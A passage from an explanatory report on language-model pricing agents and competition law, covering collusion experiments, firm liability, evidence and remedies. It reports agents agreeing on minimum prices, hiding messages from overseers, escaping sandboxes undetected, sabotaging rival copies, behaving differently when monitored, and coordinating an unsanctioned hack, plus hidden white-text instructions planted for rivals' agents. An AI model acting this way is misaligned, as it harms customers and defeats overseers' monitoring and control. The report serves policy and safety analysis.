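Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences from the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. Agents with the profit prompt wrote more of these sentences than agents with the sales prompt.

That is only a correlation, so they tested whether the notes affected prices. They rewound each run to an early period, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. On average it charged 3.9 cents more than it had the first time. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting the competitor instead, it charged 3.8 cents less. In both tests they also deleted the agent's other notes, but the deletion cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

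The effect is real but small. Even with the sales prompt, prices were 22 cents above the competitive level, so concern about price wars is probably one of several causes.

Actual retaliation was weaker still. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the profit prompt cut its own by about 1 cent in the next period, and an agent with the sales prompt by about 0.2 cents. Fish and colleagues see this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, but Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs responded far more sharply to a forced price cut. The figures for the language-model agents are averages over everyday price changes, so they may understate how an agent would respond to a large cut. Still, these agents seem to have been restrained more by the prospect of a price war than by any they had experienced.

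Nobody knows which part of a model's training produces this caution. Fish and colleagues suggest that public documents about antitrust, including court cases and papers like their own, could contribute.

### How these agents differ from Q-learning programs

Language models are already trained when sellers start using them, so they don't need the years of learning that critics objected to in the Q-learning programs. If prices had changed every 15 minutes, the agents in the three GPT-6-Luna markets in *Sticky Collusion* would have begun colluding within three to six hours.

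A language model also gets its goal in words, which makes its objective harder to specify precisely. Calvano and colleagues could nearly eliminate collusion by lowering the discount factor in a formula. Fish and colleagues tried something similar by telling agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price hardly changed, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success when they gave the agents a numerical discount factor. Two agents with a discount factor of 0 priced at the competitive level, while two with a discount factor of 0.95 charged $1.80.

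Unlike a Q-learning program, a language-model agent writes down reasons that an investigator can read, and it can write to its competitors if it has a way to reach them.

### More sellers and more variety

Keppo and colleagues tested whether collusion would survive when sellers are less alike. They used the same simulated market with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose weights anyone can download. They ran each set-up ten times for up to 1,000 periods, stopping early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods in a row.

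Their first finding is that collusion weakens as the number of sellers grows, though not steadily. They compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers enter, so the table instead uses a separate benchmark for each number of sellers, calculated from the market's demand formula.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Agents' average price | Share of the way to monopoly |
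|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.93 | $1.80 | 73% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 42% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 26% |

Three agents charged exactly the monopoly price, perhaps partly because it is a round number. With five agents, prices never settled, and the figure reported is the average of the lowest price in the last period. Keppo and colleagues put this at 3 per cent above the competitive price, but it is about 15 per cent above the correct competitive price for five sellers. Having more sellers lowered prices in this experiment, but not to the competitive level.

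They also made two sellers differ in various ways:

- A patient agent paired with one that cared only about immediate profit charged $1.62 on average.
- When only one agent could see its rival's past prices, the average was $1.58.
- A language model paired with a Q-learning program never settled, and prices ended between $1.51 and $1.58.
- A large model paired with a smaller one reached $1.78, almost as high as two large ones, but took more than twice as long.

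In a typical run of the data experiment, the agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60 and the better-informed agent undercut it at $1.55. Keppo and colleagues take this as support for the RealPage settlement's limits on sharing data. The experiment is only loosely comparable to the rental market, because landlords can still see each other's advertised rents, while the agent could not see its rival's prices.

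The title's claim that collusion is fragile is less convincing for GPT-5-mini, the newer model tested. Two patient agents running on it charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price. Differences in patience or data lowered the average to $2.00 and $2.09, still above the monopoly price. Each result comes from only five runs, but they suggest that differences between agents may offer customers little protection if prices would be high enough without them.

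### Four companies' models in one market

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested variety more directly by mixing models from four companies. Four sellers competed for 200 periods in each run, with 20 runs for each combination of models. Lee used the cheapest model from each company (Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05.

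The table shows Lee's main results using Calvano and colleagues' profit gain, on which 100 per cent is perfect collusion.

| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | $1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | $2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | $2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | $1.82 | 14 |
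| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | $1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | $1.41 | 5 |

GPT's figure is negative because it priced too high, not because it competed hard. In 14 of the 20 runs, its prices drifted up to around $3, where so many customers stopped buying that the sellers earned less than they would have under competition. In four of the Gemini runs, all four sellers opened at $3.00 and stayed there, earning less than half the competitive profit while describing a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes.

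Markets with one seller of each kind came closest to competition, but three of their 20 runs ended near the monopoly profit. Across all the combinations, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Gemini and Claude together earned more than either did alone. No effect for an individual pair remains statistically significant once Lee corrects for the number of comparisons, so the exact ranking may be partly due to chance. A regulator that encouraged firms to use different models could not assume that prices would fall.

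Lee traces much of the pattern to the opening price. Every Gemini agent in every run opened at $3.00 and every Claude agent at $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stayed at the level they had reached, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. Gemini gained little from this. When it shared a market with DeepSeek, it charged about $1.85 and DeepSeek $1.79, and the small difference gave DeepSeek a much larger share of the profit. An investigator who looked for the firm that profited most in that market would find the one that had followed Gemini's higher pricing.

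These markets do not fit the usual account of collusion, in which the threat of punishment keeps prices high. After the first 30 periods, a Gemini agent that was undercut lowered its price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time, and a Claude agent 18 per cent. Cutting its price to $1.50 while the others stayed at the monopoly price would have raised a seller's profit for that period by about 70 per cent. Many of the agents apparently kept prices high because they had stopped experimenting. If so, one firm with a more aggressive agent could bring prices down, although the others might respond more strongly to a deep cut than to the small ones Lee observed.

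### Can an investigator trust the written reasoning?

Fish and colleagues' experiment with inserted sentences shows that an agent's notes can influence its price, but not that they give the full reason for it. Lee counted how often certain words appeared in the agents' plans and lessons. Some form of "collude" or "collusion" appeared in 23 per cent of Gemini's notes but in only 0.1 per cent of GPT's, although the all-GPT markets had the highest average price. DeepSeek's agents wrote that they had reached tacit collusion both when prices were high and when prices had settled near the competitive level.

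A search for suspicious words would therefore have missed the market with the highest prices and flagged some competitive ones. The notes are more useful when read alongside the prices, for instance to find out why an agent refused to follow a competitor's discount.

Asking the model whether it would lead to collusion is even less useful. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it to help set prices would lead them to collude with other sellers. It answered no, which would have reassured a shop owner, even though the same family of models had already colluded in their simulations.

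### Agents that can talk to each other

Agents can use a private channel to agree on prices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. If sales managers had written these messages, a competition authority would have had a straightforward cartel case.

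Anthropic then removed the private channel, and the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny using a public list. This is weaker evidence of collusion, because sellers of similar goods also match prices when they compete. Anthropic does not report how high the matched prices were or how many times it ran the game.

Agents built on the same model may not need to talk much to coordinate, because they tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a software branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A shared habit could help sellers arrive at the same high price, much as all of Lee's Gemini agents opened at $3.00. But it can also end cooperation. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the others, they all betrayed at the same time and all did badly.

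Anthropic also observed sabotage in a separate experiment unrelated to pricing. Three copies of the same model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work. The conflict ended in a truce in 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5, one of the newest models, but in most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 it ended by force or not at all. A shared model therefore does not guarantee cooperation. Only one of the three agents could finish its task, whereas all the sellers in the pricing game could gain from higher prices.

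Older models also colluded when they could talk. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes auctions in which OpenAI's o3 read the logs and scored the participants' conduct for illegality from 0 to 10. Grok 4 scored at least 7 in 75 per cent of its games, o3 in 51 per cent, Claude Opus 4 in 36 per cent and GPT-4o in 23 per cent. These scores are a rough guide at best, since they come from a language model rather than a court, and o3 was itself a participant. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which models used the available channels to collude.

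Researchers have also studied whether AI agents can hide messages to each other in harmless-looking text, which would make collusion harder to detect even for someone who read everything the agents wrote.

### Telling agents not to collude

The simplest remedy would be to add a sentence to the prompt telling agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion without explaining how. The price charged by two patient agents fell from $2.31 to $1.04, just above cost and far below the competitive price of $1.47. At $1.04, each firm would earn about a tenth of its profit at the competitive price.

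The instruction therefore lowered prices further than most firms would want. The agent gave up nearly all its profit, which is not normal competition, and its owner would probably soften the wording until profits recovered, which might bring back the high prices. Keppo and colleagues add that an authority might be unable to check which instructions a firm was using.

*Institutional AI* (2026) reached the opposite result in a market where firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. According to Lee's summary, it tested pairs of agents running on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 90 runs for each set of rules. A ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but an outside system that enforced the rules did. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

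The type of collusion may explain the difference. In the earlier experiment that *Institutional AI* built on, firms sold two products, and each withdrew from the one that its rival could make more cheaply. A ban on price collusion clearly implies that an agent should charge less, but a general ban gives less guidance to an agent that leaves a product to a lower-cost producer, because that may look like sensible specialisation. Neither experiment supports relying on a prompt alone, because the same kind of instruction can have too much effect in one market and too little in another.

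Replacing the agents does not solve the problem either. *Sticky Collusion* saved the three GPT-6-Luna markets that had begun to collude and continued each in several ways. With the original agents, both firms stayed in the collusive band for all 30 additional periods. When a fresh agent took over one firm, both firms were in the band for only 9 of the 30. But the fresh agents ended the collusion by charging customers even more, because they opened near the highest price their instructions mentioned.

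### What the simulations leave out

Most of these pricing results come from the same simulated market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reuses its prompts and rules as a starting point for testing regulations. A shared test makes it easier to compare models, but repeated results in one artificial market are weak evidence about other markets. The simulated market has a few sellers with one product each, and no new sellers can enter. Demand rarely changes, and customers do not search for bargains or remember past prices.

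The simulations also leave out managers. A real shop's manager would probably notice that the agent had been charging $3 for weeks and losing most of the shop's customers, and would change its instructions or replace it. This should eliminate some of the strangest results, such as the drifting GPT prices. It would not necessarily eliminate collusion, because a manager has no reason to replace an agent that earns close to the monopoly profit.

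Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and other airlines have adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. They cite no real market in which such tools have colluded, and none of the other experimental papers documents one. Keppo and colleagues say these systems are too new to have produced enough public data.

A study like the one of German petrol stations would need frequent prices from many sellers and some way to tell when each started using a language model to set prices. Sellers may not volunteer this information. Fish and colleagues quote the law firm Winston & Strawn, which advises companies not to disclose anything about their pricing algorithms because regulators could treat the disclosure as a way of colluding.

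## How the enforcement record applies to AI agents

Some people who study AI agents want to build on competition law. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues treat markets as the standard case of collusion between AI systems and see a pressing need to adapt existing laws to it. Their definition of AI collusion covers any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, so price-fixing is only one example.

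Sceptics doubt that software needs special treatment. The competition scholar Thibault Schrepel titled a 2017 article "Here's why algorithms are NOT (really) a thing" (cited in Bostoen, *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Law*). The International Center for Law & Economics raised a similar doubt in the Atlantic City case, when it asked whether petrol stations would break the law by sharing an Excel formula. The poster sellers' case supports this view, because they would have been a cartel with or without software, and ordinary law was enough to punish them.

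Other critics think the law covers too little. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, argues that Article 101 of the EU treaty leaves a gap when self-learning systems coordinate prices without human input. The two criticisms can both be right, since the sceptics are persuasive about cases where people made the agreement and Brambilla about cases where nobody did. AI agents are harder to place because they can write to each other, and their messages may look like an agreement even though no person took part.

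### Is the firm answerable for its agent?

The European Commission already compares a pricing algorithm to an employee. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) quotes a 1983 US appeals ruling that a company can be criminally responsible for its employees' antitrust violations even if they acted against express instructions. If American courts also compared AI agents to employees, a shop whose agent discussed prices with competitors could not defend itself by showing that it had told the agent never to do so.

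*Agentic AI*, a post by Prompers, Ford and colleagues for the law firm Linklaters, predicts that authorities will apply the standard of foreseeability and reasonable care that the OECD described. It adds that many authorities, including the Commission and the CMA, do not treat a compliance programme as a reason to reduce a firm's fine.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies have shaped the agent. Suppose a shop buys a pricing agent that a vendor built on another company's language model. The shop chose the goal, the vendor wrote most of the prompt, and the model's developer may have unknowingly trained the model to avoid price wars. The OECD cites a warning from the French and German authorities that complex and opaque algorithms can make it difficult to attribute conduct to a particular firm.

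Comparing the agent to an employee suggests holding the shop responsible, since the shop put the agent to work and kept the profit. But a small shop can hardly examine a language model. If hundreds of shops use the same agent, a competition authority would achieve more by making the vendor change it.

### Can agents make an agreement that no person knew of?

Harrington argued that firms would not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act if their pricing programs had learned to collude through prices alone. Courts look for an overt act of communication, and these programs communicate only through their prices. The firms' managers do not have a common understanding either, because each adopted a program without expecting it to collude.

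He then considered whether the programs themselves could have the necessary understanding. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book for answering questions written in Chinese. The person gives correct answers but does not understand a word of them. If computers are like this, two programs can coordinate their prices without understanding that they are doing so.

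Searle argued that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. He has many critics, but even if they showed that a program can understand something, that would not establish an agreement. Each program would have to understand that the other was keeping its price high because it expected the same in return. Harrington doubted that any court would accept that programs understand this.

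Language-model agents weaken the first part of Harrington's argument. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents proposed minimum prices in writing and agreed to them. Harrington thought that programs would break the law if they coordinated through messages unrelated to ordinary competition. The second part is also weaker if firms answer for agents as they do for employees. A court could then treat the agents' messages as the firms' own, without deciding whether a language model understands anything.

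A judge might instead regard the agent as a tool. An authority would then have to show that someone at each firm knew about the arrangement, as the Lithuanian authority had to do in *Eturas*. It is unclear which view would prevail. In November 2025, the OECD found no cases dealing specifically with AI, and Hammond and colleagues describe the law on agents' contractual obligations as underdeveloped.

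People can also use agents to carry messages. Prompers and colleagues describe firms putting white text on a white background, where a competitor's agent will read it but a person will not notice it. If competitors knowingly plant such text to make each other's agents raise prices on a certain date, their managers have formed a cartel. If only one firm does it and a rival's agent obeys, the rival has not agreed to anything, although it may profit. An investigator who found the text would still have to establish whether the rival had expected it.

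Agents may hide messages from their overseers too. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which GPT-4 got a hidden message past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3.5 and never for GPT-2. The success rate rose when the two communicating models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. These models are old, so the exact rates matter less than the improvement from one to the next. A hidden message is still communication, and it would help to prove explicit collusion if somebody decoded it.

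### Harrington's ban on certain algorithms

If agents coordinate only through prices, enforcers have no messages to find. Harrington therefore proposed making certain pricing algorithms illegal per se, whether or not the firms had agreed on anything.

Breyer said that courts lack a workable remedy for tacit collusion, and Harrington attributed this to a manager's strategy existing only in the manager's head. A court sees the prices and has to guess whether they result from competition or from an expectation that competitors will punish low prices. A program's strategy is written in its code, so an authority can in principle examine it directly. Harrington would look for a scheme that rewards competitors for high prices and punishes them for low ones, which is how he defines collusion. Sethi relies on the same difference between people and programs, but argues that existing law covers tacit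 collusion by algorithms.

The idea works best for very simple programs. Suppose two firms can each charge a high or low price, and each program remembers only the previous period. Its whole strategy then consists of four entries. The table compares three of the strategies Harrington describes.

| Previous prices (own, rival's) | Always low | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | Low | High | High |
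| High, low | Low | Low | Low |
| Low, high | Low | Low | High |
| Low, low | Low | Low | Low |

An inspector would recognise grim trigger easily, because the program charges the high price only if both firms did so last time. Tit-for-tat is harder to classify because it copies the rival's last price, which can sustain collusion but is also much like a shop's promise to match any competitor's price. A ban would be easy to avoid if it left out tit-for-tat, but including it would catch a lot of ordinary price matching.

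A language model has no such table. An investigator could feed it thousands of price histories and record its answers, but the answers also depend on how the prompt is worded. The definition is also a problem, because Fish and colleagues' agents charged well above the competitive price but hardly punished small price cuts, so they might pass a test that looked for punishment. Harrington wrote his proposal before such agents existed. He also admitted that nobody knew whether programs could learn to collude in real markets, but thought it prudent to have a legal response ready in case they could.

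### Is the supplier of a common model a hub?

A developer can sell the same language model to many competing shops without passing one shop's data to another. Under the pooled-data test that separates the two hotel cases, those shops resemble the Las Vegas hotels, whose guests lost their lawsuit. The developer would also be hard to pursue under *AC-Treuhand*, because it may not know that its customers' prices are moving together.

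The OECD expects a greater risk of collusion when competitors rely on the same model provider, and discusses this risk under hub-and-spoke arrangements. Japan's competition authority has suggested that firms using the same algorithm may break Japanese law if they share an understanding that it will coordinate their prices, even if they neither pool data nor communicate directly. That understanding would be the "rim" of the arrangement, meaning the agreement among competitors, and the developer might be innocent. But an authority would need evidence of the understanding, and two shops choosing the same popular model is not evidence of one.

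Agents that run on the same model might also coordinate in a way that involves neither messages nor punishment. Some decision theorists argue that when you face a near copy of yourself, you should expect it to choose as you do. In an example of Harrington's, two firms earn 2 each if both charge a low price and 4 each if both charge a high one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 6 and the other earns 1. Suppose an agent believes that its rival will make the same choice as itself with probability p. Its expected profits are then

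high price: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

low price: 2p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 4p

The high price is better if p is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. An agent that reasoned this way would charge the high price even if the two firms competed only once, so it would not need to fear retaliation.

There is no evidence that pricing agents reason this way, and in one of Anthropic's games, copies of the same model all betrayed each other. But the reasoning illustrates why Hammond and colleagues expect the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion to break down for some AI agents. A common origin can link two agents' choices, and a court looking for a hub, a message or a threat would find none.

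Price data might help identify a common understanding. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* describes a newer test by Harrington for agreements to adopt a third party's pricing algorithm. If firms have such an agreement, the algorithm's prices should rise as more firms adopt it, and adopters should charge more on average than other firms. An authority could try this test on a market where many sellers use the same language model, if it could find out which sellers use it.

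In small German petrol markets, margins rose only when every station had adopted pricing software, and nobody has shown that those stations had an agreement. Prices that rise with adoption could therefore mean that AI agents had learned to accommodate each other without agreeing to. Harrington's test is meant to be used with other evidence, which is probably necessary for AI agents.

The sceptics' comparison with Excel is stronger here than it was for the Atlantic City hotels, because a general-purpose model has many uses and each shop adds its own instructions and data. The OECD notes that firms can also fine-tune a model (train it further for their own needs), which makes competitors' systems less alike. But unlike a spreadsheet, a language model may have a built-in tendency to avoid price wars, which would affect every shop that uses it. This is a good reason to test widely used models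 for such tendencies, even if their developers are not hubs in the legal sense.

### What could investigators use as evidence?

The poster case depended on emails between two people. An AI agent can leave a fuller record, which may include its prompt, the prices and web pages it read, the messages it sent, its notes and its written reasoning.

Investigators could also replay an agent's decisions, which they cannot do with a sales manager's. Suppose a shop's agent refused one day to follow a competitor's discount. If the shop has kept everything the agent read that day, and the same version of the model is still available, an investigator can run the decision again after changing the competitor's price or removing a suspicious line from the agent's notes. Fish and colleagues reran parts of their simulations in a similar way. Because the model's answers vary, one replay would prove little,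 but several hundred could show what the agent was responding to.

Written reasoning is becoming less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Deciding not to start a price war probably takes much less thought, so an agent may be able to do it without writing anything about competitors.

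Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they do so less reliably over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this with explicit instructions, so the result does not measure how often models leave things out without being told to. It does make the prompt more useful as evidence, because a firm that wanted its agent's notes to look innocent would have to instruct the agent to write them that way, and an investigator might find the instruction.

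A log can record an agent's actions whether or not the agent is honest, but a monitor that reads only the log can miss misconduct. The institute tested whether models could escape simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a model can do. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off, and the figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

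Tacit collusion may be harder to spot in a log than an escape, because an escape breaks a definite rule, while a colluding pricing agent's log might contain only lawful price changes.

Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI systems that nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers should not make AI more capable if doing so makes it harder to scrutinize. Competition authorities could respond by requiring better records. The OECD mentions a proposal for after-the-event audit rights, or for compulsory documentation of models, training data and algorithms, as an alternative to new prohibitions. For AI agents, the documentation should include the exact model version, and somebody would have to keep that version running. Otherwise investigators would have a record of the agent's inputs but could not replay its decisions.

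### Which remedies carry over?

The restrictions on RealPage's use of data would apply well to a vendor that pools its clients' data through an AI agent or a developer that trains on its customers' conversations, but not to two agents that read only each other's public prices.

An authority could apply the idea of separation to communication as well as data, and bar competitors' pricing agents from contacting each other. This rule is easy to state and would have prevented the explicit deal in Anthropic's experiment, but not the price matching that continued without a private channel.

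Prompers and colleagues recommend that a person confirm an agent's high-risk actions. Although they do not mention it, this could help a competition authority, because a manager who approves each price increase knows about it, and the cases on shared software often depend on who knew what. For the same reason, a firm might prefer to leave its agent unsupervised unless the law required supervision. Approval is also impractical for an agent that changes thousands of prices an hour.

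RealPage also has to accept a monitor who can inspect its code. A monitor of AI agents would also need their prompts and logs, and would probably use another AI system to read them all. Hammond and colleagues point out that many methods for keeping AI safe depend on AI systems not cooperating with each other. If a firm's pricing agent and compliance agent ran on the same model, they might share blind spots even without colluding. Using a different developer's model for the compliance agent would reduce this risk but not remove it.

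Developers already test their models before release, but testing one model alone cannot show how several will interact. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) warns that evaluations of individual models may miss the risks of collusion, and that more capable systems may be better at colluding. A shop could test its pricing agent in a simulated market against copies of itself, agents built on other models, and a simple program that always undercuts. If prices fell only when the undercutting program was present, the shop would know that its agent tended to keep prices high.

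An agent that passes such a test could still collude later. The simulated rivals may differ from the real ones, and 凤凰网科技 reports that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. Testing is more useful for finding agents that collude readily than for certifying that an agent does not.

Some remedies change the market rather than the agents. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which forcing sellers to choose from more widely spaced prices made collusion harder. Like Germany's limit on fuel price increases, such a rule would apply to every seller regardless of its software, so enforcing it would not require understanding the agents. But honest sellers would also lose some freedom to set prices. Most research of this kind also uses simple economic models.

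### Where competition law stops

Competition law protects markets, so it is of little use when agents coordinate against the people who run them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a several-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents all belonged to one company and were not selling anything, so there was no competition between them to restrict.

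The employee comparison also doesn't help a company control its own agents, though it does make the company answerable to outsiders for what they do. Hammond and colleagues include collusion among one company's agents in their definition of AI collusion because agents can have common interests that their operators do not share. Economists usually start with rivals who would each gain by undercutting the others. Many of competition law's remedies work by restoring that incentive, but agents that all share the same goal may have no such incentive to restore.

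### When AI developers agree to slow down

Competition law can also restrain cooperation that is meant to make AI safer. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing their progress. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Six days after the essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They allege that the companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, and that this made paid subscriptions less valuable.

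The subscribers could rely on public statements instead of leaked emails. They claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said two days later that his company would not wait for one. The subscribers cite this exchange as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. Companies that discuss their cooperation openly are easier to sue than two shops whose agents silently keep prices high, even if the companies' purpose is better.

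The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself and, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. Their lawyer argues that private agreements between powerful companies are a dangerous way to control AI. The case for cooperation is that a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. In July, senior employees of several AI companies had signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

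Most of the unnamed antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for safety cooperation, though many wanted guidance from the authorities. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that it protected the public. That precedent could make it hard for AI companies to justify a slowdown by its safety benefits alone.

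Several of the experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. A letter could, for example, approve the exchange of safety test results but not discussions of prices or release dates. It would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, so companies that followed it could still face a case like *Buist*.
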